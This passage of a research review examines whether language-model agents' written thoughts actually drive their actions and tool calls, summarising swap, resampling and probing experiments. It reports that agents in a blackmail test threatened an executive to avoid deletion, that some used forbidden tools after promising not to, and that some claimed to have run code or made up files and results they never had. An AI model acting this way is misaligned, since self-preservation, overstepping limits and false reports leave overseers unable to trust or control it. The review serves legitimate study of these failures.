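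Mistakes in the thoughts also led to mistakes in the actions. In all 21 cases where Qwen3-8B reasoned and still moved a newly locked file, the file's lock status had also changed earlier, and the thought concluded that the file was unlocked. The researchers suspected that the model was confusing the new announcement with the old one, so they labelled each announcement with its position in the history. In a fresh run of the test, the labels reduced unsafe moves from 26 to 13 out of 75 when the model reasoned, but had no clear effect when it didn't. This is consistent with the labels working by correcting the thought.

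### Changing a fact without changing the plan

A more precise edit had almost no effect. Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock in the model's finished thought, changing "locked" to "unlocked" and vice versa. Most of the thoughts contained at least one such statement. As a control, they put the original words in capitals instead. Across both models, the reversal changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair.

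One edited thought, for example, listed alpha.log as unlocked but then included an instruction not to touch it, and ended with the claim that report.txt was the only unlocked file. The agent locked report.txt and left alpha.log where it was. It followed the plan at the end of the thought, which still reflected the original fact.

Swapping the whole thought shows that it had a large influence on the action, but a researcher who had tried only this edit might have concluded that it had none. For Qwen3-8B, the edit did raise the log-probability of moving a locked file, but only by 28% as much as the full swap did, which was not enough to change the command. The edit also came after the model had written its plan, so it can't show whether the lock statement had shaped that plan.

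Old thoughts show a similar pattern. When Qwen3.5-9B had to act without a new thought, it issued 9.75 forbidden commands per 100 decisions with its earlier thoughts deleted and 1.0 with them kept. Keeping only the sentences about locks lowered the rate from 9.75 to 6.0, and keeping only the sentences about what to check or do next lowered it to 3.25. The researchers sorted the sentences with simple word rules, so the categories are rough.

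### Deleting old thoughts from long tasks

Studies of longer tasks disagree about whether old thoughts matter. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers deleted all earlier thinking from an agent's context on 80 coding, office, security and web tasks, which cut the agent's total input by 63.6%. They conclude from their deletion tests that much of the old reasoning was redundant.

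On the other hand, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains from keeping earlier thoughts, especially on software engineering and many-step searches. *DeepTool* (2026) reports that keeping them helped on all seven benchmarks, with a 3.2% gain on a set of mathematics problems. Both systems keep old thoughts by design, so removing them may hurt performance simply because the model's input becomes unfamiliar, whatever the thoughts contain. Old thoughts may also store conclusions that would take a long time to work out again from the tool results. In the file-lock task, the agent could usually reconstruct everything from a short history.

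An experimenter who looks only at final scores could also miss most of the influence of an agent's thoughts on what it does. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, deleting a random 10% of the reasoning tokens cut total input by 60.5%, while deleting 20% cut it by only 44.0%. If each deletion had only removed its own tokens, the larger one would have cut input more. But a small deletion could change one tool call, which changed what the agent saw next and then the rest of the run. Two runs of the same agent can also diverge by chance, so the deletions don't explain all of these changes.

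### Moving through a grid

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar swap on GPT-OSS-20B. The agent has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. At each step the model receives the whole grid and whether it has the key, but nothing from earlier steps. It then writes a thought and chooses left, right, up or down.

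The researchers first tracked the model's choice by cutting the thought short at many points and making the model choose a move. Before the thought began, the model assigned an average probability of 0.34 to the move it eventually made, compared with 0.25 if all four moves were equally likely. In the final quarter of the thought, the average was 0.92. The preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through. These moves were therefore much less settled in advance than the tool choices that Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict with probes.

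The model still usually chose its move before stating it. In 753 of the 1,276 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence stating the model's final move. The forced answers had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

For the swap, Okcu and colleagues paired the prompt from one decision with the beginning of a thought from another decision that had ended in a different move. They cut the borrowed thought at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and made the model choose at once. Over 396 mismatched pairs, the move that matched the borrowed thought received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the cut, while the move that matched the prompt received 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

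The result for the shortest cuts is odd because the first tenth of a thought normally leaves the model far from certain about its eventual move, yet a borrowed tenth gave that move a probability of about 0.6. The mismatched pairs may have included many decisions that the model tended to make early. The results for longer cuts are easier to understand, since by then the thought usually contains a route.

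In a second experiment, they added one sentence to an unfinished thought, telling the model to double-check the grid and naming the model's second-choice move as the correct one. The table covers the 201 cases in which the second-choice move was not the one the model eventually made.

| Probability of the model's eventual move before the sentence | Switched to the named move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
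| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect came from the content. But the test makes it very easy for the text to determine the choice, because the model must answer immediately after reading that the correct move is up, with no chance to recheck the grid and reject the claim. The test shows that the latest sentence can determine the answer, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the model continued thinking.

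### Why editing hidden states did less

Okcu and colleagues had much less success when they changed the hidden states. A probe on the last 12 tokens of the unfinished thought could estimate fairly well how decided the model was. But adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal size. When they replaced the hidden states at all 12 tokens with those from another decision, the model switched to that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

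This seems to conflict with the tool-call experiments, where steering often changed the action. In those experiments, the researchers usually added their vector throughout the thought, so it could affect every word the model wrote. The grid experiment changed a few positions after the model had written the text, and the model could still read the rest of the thought. The researchers in the grid experiment also had no direction already known to work in this model, so they may have chosen the wrong one.

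*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gives a more direct example of text undoing an edit. The model read a history in which objects changed places, and the researchers transplanted hidden states that corresponded to a different arrangement. When the model had to answer immediately, the transplant changed where it said the object was. When it could reason first, it restated the starting arrangement, worked through the swaps again and gave the correct location. The only trace of the edit was that its reasoning was about 40% longer than usual. The model could recover because the history contained everything it needed. In a counting task where the history lacked the necessary information, reasoning did not restore the right count.

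Thinking can also make an action fit better with information the model already has. Okcu and colleagues call the mismatch the belief-action gap. They use probes to estimate where the model represents itself as being, and infer from its past moves how much it values each position. If g(a) is the value of the position that move a leads to, and a* is the move it makes, then

R = max E[g(a)] − E[g(a*)],

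where the maximum is over the four moves and E averages over the positions that the probe considers possible. R is zero if the model makes the best move by its own estimated values. It fell from 0.467 without thinking to 0.268 with it.

The probe identified the model's exact position from its hidden states 34.8% of the time before the thought and 13.1% afterwards. In three cases, the model walked into a wall after thinking, although it answered correctly when asked whether the wall was there. Like the agent with the table of locks, it could report a fact without acting on it. The gap is a rough measure, because the estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new positions, even after it had thought.

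### Handwritten and resampled sentences

In all these swaps, the model had to act on the changed text immediately. If it can keep thinking, it may ignore an inserted sentence or find reasons to reject it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a test in which an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's email. Alex learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to delete the assistant and is having an affair. Some models then use the email tool to threaten to expose the affair.

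To try to discourage the threat, the researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning, such as an expression of doubt or a question about ethics. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from a different model or from another run of the same model. As an alternative, they used resampling, in which they cut the reasoning at the chosen point, let the model write many possible next sentences and picked one with the desired meaning. A resampled sentence is therefore something the model could well have written at that point.

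The handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed how often the model made threats. The resampled ones had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the threats. The researchers also checked whether the model responded to the inserted sentence in the reasoning just after it. The table shows how often the model didn't, in this test and in two others, one where it might report wrongdoing and one with mathematics problems.

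| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no response (%) | Whistleblowing: no response (%) | Mathematics: no response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Same model, another run | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

In one blackmail run, the model had just written that only Johnson could start the deletion. The researchers added "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model carried on discussing Johnson's keycard. In another run, the model had written that Johnson's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", and the model then turned to the idea of emailing the board. Unlike the researchers' sentence, which could be about anything, the resampled one objects to a particular idea. Some of the advantage of resampled sentences may therefore come from their being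 more specific rather than from the model having written them.

Resampling also works only where the model can produce the desired sentence. If the model would never express doubt at a given point, there is no such sample to select. Resampling is therefore better for testing whether a model's ordinary thoughts influence its actions than for testing how it responds to unusual text. A handwritten edit may have no effect simply because the model detected that the sentence didn't fit, or returned to its earlier line of thought.

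The mathematics results are an exception, since the model was least likely to ignore handwritten sentences there. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. So whether handwritten edits understate a thought's influence, and by how much, depends on the task.

### Ideas that return after deletion

Deleting a sentence can also understate its influence, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the reasoning. For a sentence S, they then calculated

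importance(S) = D(p(actions without the idea) ‖ p(actions with S)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if removing the idea makes no difference to what the model does.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were easy to remove and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, although someone reading the log would naturally take them as the motive for the blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Johnson about the affair, were more important. This resembles the file-lock result, where changing the stated facts had little effect as long as the plan stayed the same. An agent's plan may predict its next action better than its stated reasons do.

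A sentence can also predict an action while barely influencing it. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B read CVs and decided whether to interview the candidates. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it almost always gave that answer, but the sentence had a tiny causal effect because the earlier text had already made the answer likely. A remark that the question was only whether to interview the candidate had more influence, raising the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points.

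The influence of a whole thought can build up from many such small effects. Macar and colleagues collected reasoning in which a model had followed a hint about a multiple-choice answer without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the question, gave the model longer and longer portions of that reasoning, and let it finish 100 times from each point. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, and no single sentence was decisive. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's finding that unfaithful reasoning can help change a model's answer, and it explains why editing one sentence may have no measurable effect.

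### Why the older and newer results differ

Much of the difference comes from what each study edited. Bhambri and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt and counted wins, which measured whether a style of prompting was useful. Mouseli and Moayedi, like Okcu and colleagues, changed the text immediately before an action and measured the action itself. This is a far more sensitive test of influence, though it gives the model no chance to correct the text. An agent that follows a bad thought might win as few games as one that ignores all its thoughts, but researchers can distinguish the two by swapping the thought and checking whether the action changes.

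Tasks differ too, and some newer experiments have also found that thoughts add little. In *ReCAP* (2025), an agent that prepared a cheeseburger in a simulated kitchen over 23 to 40 steps succeeded about as often when it wrote no thoughts. But it still broke the task into smaller steps in writing, so it was still planning in text. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), removing a scratchpad from an agent that solves visual puzzles lowered its score from 57.5% to 51.75%. That experiment doesn't show whether the scratchpad helped because of its content or because of the extra computation.

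Thoughts can help with one part of a task and interfere with another. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that thinking before each action made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 better at planning but worse at navigation and precise alignment. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 mini would leave code alone when someone reported a bug that didn't exist. It did so 61.5% of the time at the lowest thinking effort and 65.8% at the highest, which is well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. These results concern whether thoughts improve behaviour, and they are all compatible with actions depending on what the thoughts say.

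Models with reasoning training may respond more to a changed thought than the older ReAct agents, because they have learned to produce answers that follow their own long reasoning, while the older agents imitated thoughts from a prompt. No experiment here compares the two on the same swap. The format also matters. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave the base version of Qwen3-8B a plain-text prompt and deleted its old thoughts, asking it to reason first made no difference to its violation rate, mainly because it had mostly stopped writing reasoning.

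Larger models may also depend less on a thought for a simple task. In the file-lock experiments, reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by 11.5 for the 14-billion-parameter version. A much larger model might need no thought to avoid a locked file. But it could still follow a swapped thought, as the models in Cox and colleagues' experiments followed misleading reasoning on questions they could answer without it.

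## Do agents make the tool calls they describe?

An agent can write a sensible thought and then fail to act on it. In the bridge example, the agent needs today's date, writes that it needs it, calls get_date, counts from the returned date and reports the answer. It can fail at any of these steps and still produce a log that reads smoothly. It might write that it will check the date and never make the call, or make the call and then count from a date it guessed.

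### Needing a tool

Whether a model needs a tool depends on what it can do alone. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Chung-En Sun and colleagues tested six Qwen and Llama models on a set of tasks called When2Tool. The tasks range from 20 + 20 to arithmetic with trillions, and from the capital of France to facts about fictional entities. Each model first tried the tasks without tools, and the researchers counted a tool as necessary for each task it failed. Their linear probes predicted this label from hidden states at the end of the prompt, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96.

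Sun and colleagues conclude that the models already represent internally when they need a tool. But these probes, like those for tool calls, may only be picking up features of the question, since a multiplication in the trillions looks different from a small sum. The AUROC stayed above 0.83 within each of three difficulty levels, so the probes did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. Each level still mixes 15 kinds of task, though, so a probe could do well by learning which kinds the model tends to fail.

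Yize Cheng and colleagues used a stricter definition in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They asked the model each question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if any answer was wrong. They then offered the model a calculator for arithmetic, or a search tool for TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common mistakes. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which the model's tool use didn't match its need.

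| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | TruthfulQA: needed, not called | TruthfulQA: called, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 15.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 20.1 | 12.7 |

The two kinds of mismatch total 26.5% to 54.0% for arithmetic and 30.8% to 41.8% for TruthfulQA. These totals overstate the practical harm, because someone who can multiply 34 by 75 in their head may still sensibly use a calculator, and a model that fails one time in ten will usually be right without one.

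Cheng and colleagues also trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict whether the model would fail without the tool and the other to predict whether it was about to call the tool. A question can score high on one and low on the other. The early signals that Esakkiraja and colleagues found concern the call, so they don't show that a model has detected a need for the tool. The When2Tool probes detect that need, but not a decision to act on it.

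The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular at the end of the prompt, just before the model produces its first token. In the last layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA.

In most of the mismatches, the necessity probe was right and the model's action was wrong. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing. But the probe was trained to match the necessity labels and the model's actions were not, so we would expect the probe to do better. The near-zero cosine between the need and action directions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, and need and action were only loosely related in the models' behaviour.

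The information in the hidden states is still useful. When the researchers used the necessity probe to force or block calls on new questions, Qwen3-8B's mismatch on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. But a classifier outside the model made those decisions, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had already determined the right choice but failed to act on it.

A tool can also affect a model that doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports tests of six models on questions they could answer from their own knowledge. Offering a related but useless tool lowered the share of questions they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so counting unnecessary calls would have missed most of this effect.

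### Saying it and calling it

A model's answer to whether it needs a tool is a poor measure of actual need, but it predicts fairly well what the model does next. Cheng and colleagues asked their four models this yes-or-no question before each problem. The answers barely correlated with actual need (coefficients from −0.04 to 0.23, where 1 would be perfect). Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every TruthfulQA question.

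Yet the models mostly acted as they had answered. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B contradicted its own yes or no in 2.1% of cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 19.6%. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B contradicted itself much more often, in 36.4% of cases. Asking the question also changed whether the models called a tool in 18% to 49% of cases, compared with having them solve the problem directly. This fits the evidence from swapped thoughts that text just before an action can influence it, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the answer from the effect of being asked.

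*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 18 models and 1,076 tasks. In one run, the model had to list the tools a task required without using any. In another, it worked normally, and the researchers recorded the tools it called. The paper's "directional gap" is the percentage of tasks where the model listed the right tools but acted wrongly, minus the percentage where it listed the wrong tools but acted correctly.

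Switching to a thinking variant of Qwen3-235B cut this gap from 42.58 points to 1.96 on tasks that required a tool. This could mean that thinking helps a model do what it knows it should, but the results for tasks that required no tool, such as translation, suggest another explanation. The table's columns for correct actions combine tasks where the model listed the right tools with tasks where it didn't.

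| Model | Gap, tools required | Acted correctly, tools required (%) | Gap, no tools required | Acted correctly, no tools required (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | +42.58 | 54.5 | −37.18 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | +1.96 | 94.5 | +6.28 | 18.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instruct | +10.00 | 88.1 | +8.55 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | +3.87 | 93.2 | +33.67 | 11.1 |

Both thinking variants were more likely to call tools when they needed them, but also when they didn't, so much of the improvement could come from calling tools more often in general. On 42% of the tasks that required no tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking correctly judged that none was necessary and then called one anyway. A model trained to reason can also still have a large gap when tools are required, as DeepSeek-R1 did, at 44.51 points.

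Some models describe tool calls but don't make them. Sun and colleagues tried a prompt inspired by ReAct that told each model to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting. The models wrote that they were going to call tools but produced almost no valid calls, so the tools didn't run. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%.

The failure may have had more to do with format than intention. A model that has started writing prose may continue in prose, which the parser won't recognise as a call. Someone who read only the thoughts would see a competent agent about to use a calculator, but counting the executed calls would reveal the problem immediately.

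In another experiment, Sun and colleagues wrote the announcement themselves. They started each response with either "I need to use a tool for this question" or a sentence saying that the model could solve it directly, depending on the necessity probe's prediction. This gave them fine control over how often the Qwen models called tools. The Llama models only partly followed the sentences, and the researchers regained control only by forcing the output to begin as a structured call or a final answer.

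### From reasons to decision to action

An agent may make the call it announced even if that call doesn't fit its own reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) separated the step from reasoning to announcement from the step from announcement to action, using simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker. The agents made poker moves rather than tool calls, but they submitted them in JSON, as they would a tool call.

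The decisions depend on two numbers. Equity is the player's estimated chance of winning the pot. Pot odds are the cost of staying in, divided by the size of the pot once the player has paid it. If staying in costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10 / (50 + 10) = 0.167. In one version of the experiment, the prompt told the agent to write both numbers, restate the following rule, tag its decision and then submit its move:

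- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds.
- Otherwise call, which in poker means paying to stay in.

In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 restated the raising rule correctly and gave plausible values for its equity (0.42) and the pot odds (0.167). The rule required a raise because the equity was above the threshold of 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. But the agent tagged its decision as "call" and explained that the hand's "marginal strength" didn't justify raising.

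Agents almost always carried out the decision they had tagged. The tag and the move disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Haiku and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although DeepSeek wrote a usable tag in only 62% of its responses. Haiku's decisions contradicted its own numbers and rule much more often, at 11.3%, while the rate for DeepSeek was only modestly higher, at 3.1%.

Wang also inferred the decision from the agents' prose with a simple program that searched for phrases such as "should raise". The inferred decision differed from the actual move in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most of these mismatches were errors by the program, which often picked a move the agent had considered and rejected. Anyone measuring how often agents act against their thoughts has to rule out such misreadings first.

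The low rates come from tags that the agent wrote just before the move, when it had little left to decide, so copying the tag was easy. A plan written twenty steps earlier might predict the action much less well.

When Haiku broke its stated rule, it chose the more cautious move in 99.5% of cases. Wang attributes this to hedging, and telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically halved these errors, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. But the rule makes cautious errors more likely. If nobody has bet, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. An agent that broke the rule at random in such hands would always look too cautious. Haiku may also have been applying ordinary poker judgment to a crude rule, in which case its remark about a marginal hand was a real reason for its move.

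Studies of software agents find a similarly small mismatch between thoughts and tool calls. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) examined 120 runs (2,822 steps) of three bug-fixing agents and labelled by hand whether each action followed sensibly from the thought before it. The action didn't follow in 1.4% of steps for RepairAgent, 3.2% for OpenHands and 3.7% for AutoCodeRover.

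These rare mismatches could disrupt a run. In one case, RepairAgent had found a plausible patch and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty patch. It became confused and continued until step 38, although it had the correct patch at step 6. All three agents had higher mismatch rates in failed runs than in successful ones (3.5% versus 1.0% for OpenHands). This is a correlation, and difficult bugs may cause both the mismatches and the failures.

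A high rate of agreement between an agent's written thoughts and its tool calls doesn't show that the thoughts guided the calls. An agent that had already chosen to run the tests before writing "I should run the tests" would also score perfectly.

Agents can also break commitments about tools. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes promised never to use a forbidden tool and then used it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found 219 cases across six models in which the agent refused a harmful request in words but attempted the forbidden call, even though its instructions stressed safety.

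### Using the result

An agent may ignore a tool's result. Bouzenia and Pradel judged that a result had no influence on the next action in 5.1% of cases for OpenHands, 5.6% for RepairAgent and 25.8% for AutoCodeRover. In a typical example, the agent receives new search results and then proposes a fix that uses none of them. RepairAgent's rate was 0.9% in successful runs and 6.5% in failed ones. The researchers looked only at the next action, so some of these results may have influenced later actions.

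Changing the tool's result is a more direct test. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false but plausible output from a web search, a code executor or another language model. On average, the agents adopted the false output 68.0% of the time with web search and more than a third of the time with each of the other tools. The false output often replaced a correct answer the model had given without tools.

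This is good evidence that tool results affect agents' answers, even when the effect is harmful. The agents' reasoning was a less reliable guide to their answers. Some agents questioned the false result in their reasoning, or wrote the right answer there, and still adopted the false result.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that differ only in the text their tool calls return. Accurate text helped, but persistently misleading text left agents worse off than those that received no evidence from their calls. Telling agents to be sceptical helped only modestly. So although retrieved text helped ReAct avoid inventing facts, it can also mislead an agent when the text is wrong.

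Other calls seem to change very little. *ToolGate* (2026) tested an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that handles images, by having it answer immediately before and after each tool call. Most calls left the answer unchanged, and calls that corrected an answer were about as common as calls that spoiled one. When the model had the right answer and the tool returned something wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). That is much lower than the adoption rates Yang and colleagues found, but the tasks differ, and an image may give the model better grounds for rejecting a bad result. Two automated annotation runs also disagreed on 35% of the cases, so the labels are rough.

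An agent can use a tool's result even when its answer stays the same. If the model in the bridge example already guesses that today is 2 March, a call that returns 2 March leaves its answer at 12 days. That answer may still depend on the result, in which case a result of 5 March would have changed it to 9. Comparing the model's answers under two different results would reveal this dependence, which a comparison of its answers before and after the call would miss.

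How the software presents a result can affect whether the agent uses it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes agents answering 158 chemistry questions with a simulator whose output could be up to 846,800 characters long. Developers often save such long output to a file and show the agent only a pointer or a preview. The researchers re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls to check whether each agent had computed the correct value. When agents saw a table of contents instead of the full output, they computed the correct value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. An agent that computed the correct value but didn't give it had chosen a suitable tool and run it successfully, and made its mistake afterwards.

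### Reporting calls that never ran

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. When a user asked for a large prime number, the model gave one and claimed to have found it with a Python program. The number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake instead of acknowledging that no program had run. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

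OpenAI designed o3 to use Python and other tools while it reasons, so in its usual setting a claim to have run code would often be true. The model may have kept making such claims in a setting where they were false. Transluce suggested that the interface also contributed by discarding the model's reasoning from earlier turns. When the user asked how it had found the number, the model no longer had access to that reasoning and had to make up a plausible answer. This could explain the false account of the method, but not the original claim to have run a program.

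False reports also occur when an agent has tools and they break. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken file reader or a document that didn't exist. They compared what the final report claimed with what had happened in the run. If Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, g is the goal, R is the report and T is the full record of the run, they count a case as deceptive when

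Φ(R, g) > Φ(T, g).

In other words, the report indicates success and the run was a failure. This definition requires no intention to deceive.

In one type of task, the user asked about an attached file that the agent had no working tool to open. GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate of the 11 models, while Kimi-K2 failed to report it in 97.5%. When asked to download a document they couldn't get, some agents created a file themselves and presented it as the download. These agents did run a real command to create the file, and the user could open it without noticing anything wrong.

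The answer format may explain some of the cases where agents didn't mention a broken tool. Guo and colleagues found that strict output formats made unreported failures more common, and an agent told to reply with one letter has little room to report one. The format doesn't excuse making up a file, though, and an agent could have passed by saying it was guessing, because the study counted openly labelled guesses as honest.

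Later models are better at admitting that they lack a tool, though progress has been uneven. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives results for 500 prompts that required unavailable tools, such as a shell or a database. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided making anything up in 35.1% of cases, the later Opus 4.6 in 26.0%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 84.8%. The earlier models often wrote both a fake tool call and a fake result. Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

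*AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a similar difference between models. In one case, an agent handling disaster relief had instructions to verify that resources were available before requesting them, but the researchers had removed the verification tool. One model invented its results without making any tool calls. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the missing tool and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 said that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed.

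Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. The problem still occurs in ordinary work, however. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic screened 886 everyday coding sessions that used a near-final version of Mythos 5. The most common failure was stating an unverified guess as fact, which happened 41 times. The screening relied on Claude to find the failures, so it may have missed some.

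### What genuine tool use can mean

For an agent to have genuinely used a tool, a call must have run, and its result must have changed what followed. Suppose the context is c, the call is a, and the tool could return r or r′. The second condition is that

p(what follows | c, a, r) ≠ p(what follows | c, a, r′)

for at least some realistic r′ that ought to matter, such as a different date in the bridge example. A result can also matter by changing the agent's next call, even if its final answer stays the same.

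Under this definition, an agent can genuinely use a tool even if the thought before the call is unfaithful or missing. An agent that shows poor judgment by believing a corrupted search result has still genuinely used the search tool.

An agent can run a tool and use the result to reach a conclusion the result can't support. In *AgentAbstain*, for example, Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that didn't check whether a person could plausibly have been in the recorded places, then treated the evidence as fully verified. OpenAI tests newer models for a behaviour it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which it had observed in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classes as deceptive. Judging by the name, these calls serve a purpose other than the one a user would assume.

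Several of these questions have answers in the records kept by the software that runs the tools. Others require new runs of the agent.

| Question | How to check it | Are existing logs enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the call run, and with what arguments? | Look for it in the software's record of executed calls | Yes |
| Did the tool return an error? | Read the stored result | Yes |
| Did the agent report the failure? | Compare the error with the final reply | Yes |
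| Does a reported figure match the tool's output? | Compare the two values | Yes |
| Did the result change what followed? | Replace the result and run the agent again | Sometimes |
| Did the model need the tool? | Have it attempt the task repeatedly without the tool | No |
| Did the thought affect the call? | Change the thought and hold everything else fixed | No |

The record of tool calls and results has to come from the software, since a model can invent both. A figure in a call may match one in an earlier result and still have come from the model's memory, so the record is most informative when the tool returns something the model couldn't have guessed. If a search returns a random 12-digit order number and the agent's next call contains that number, the result clearly influenced the call, whatever the agent wrote in between.
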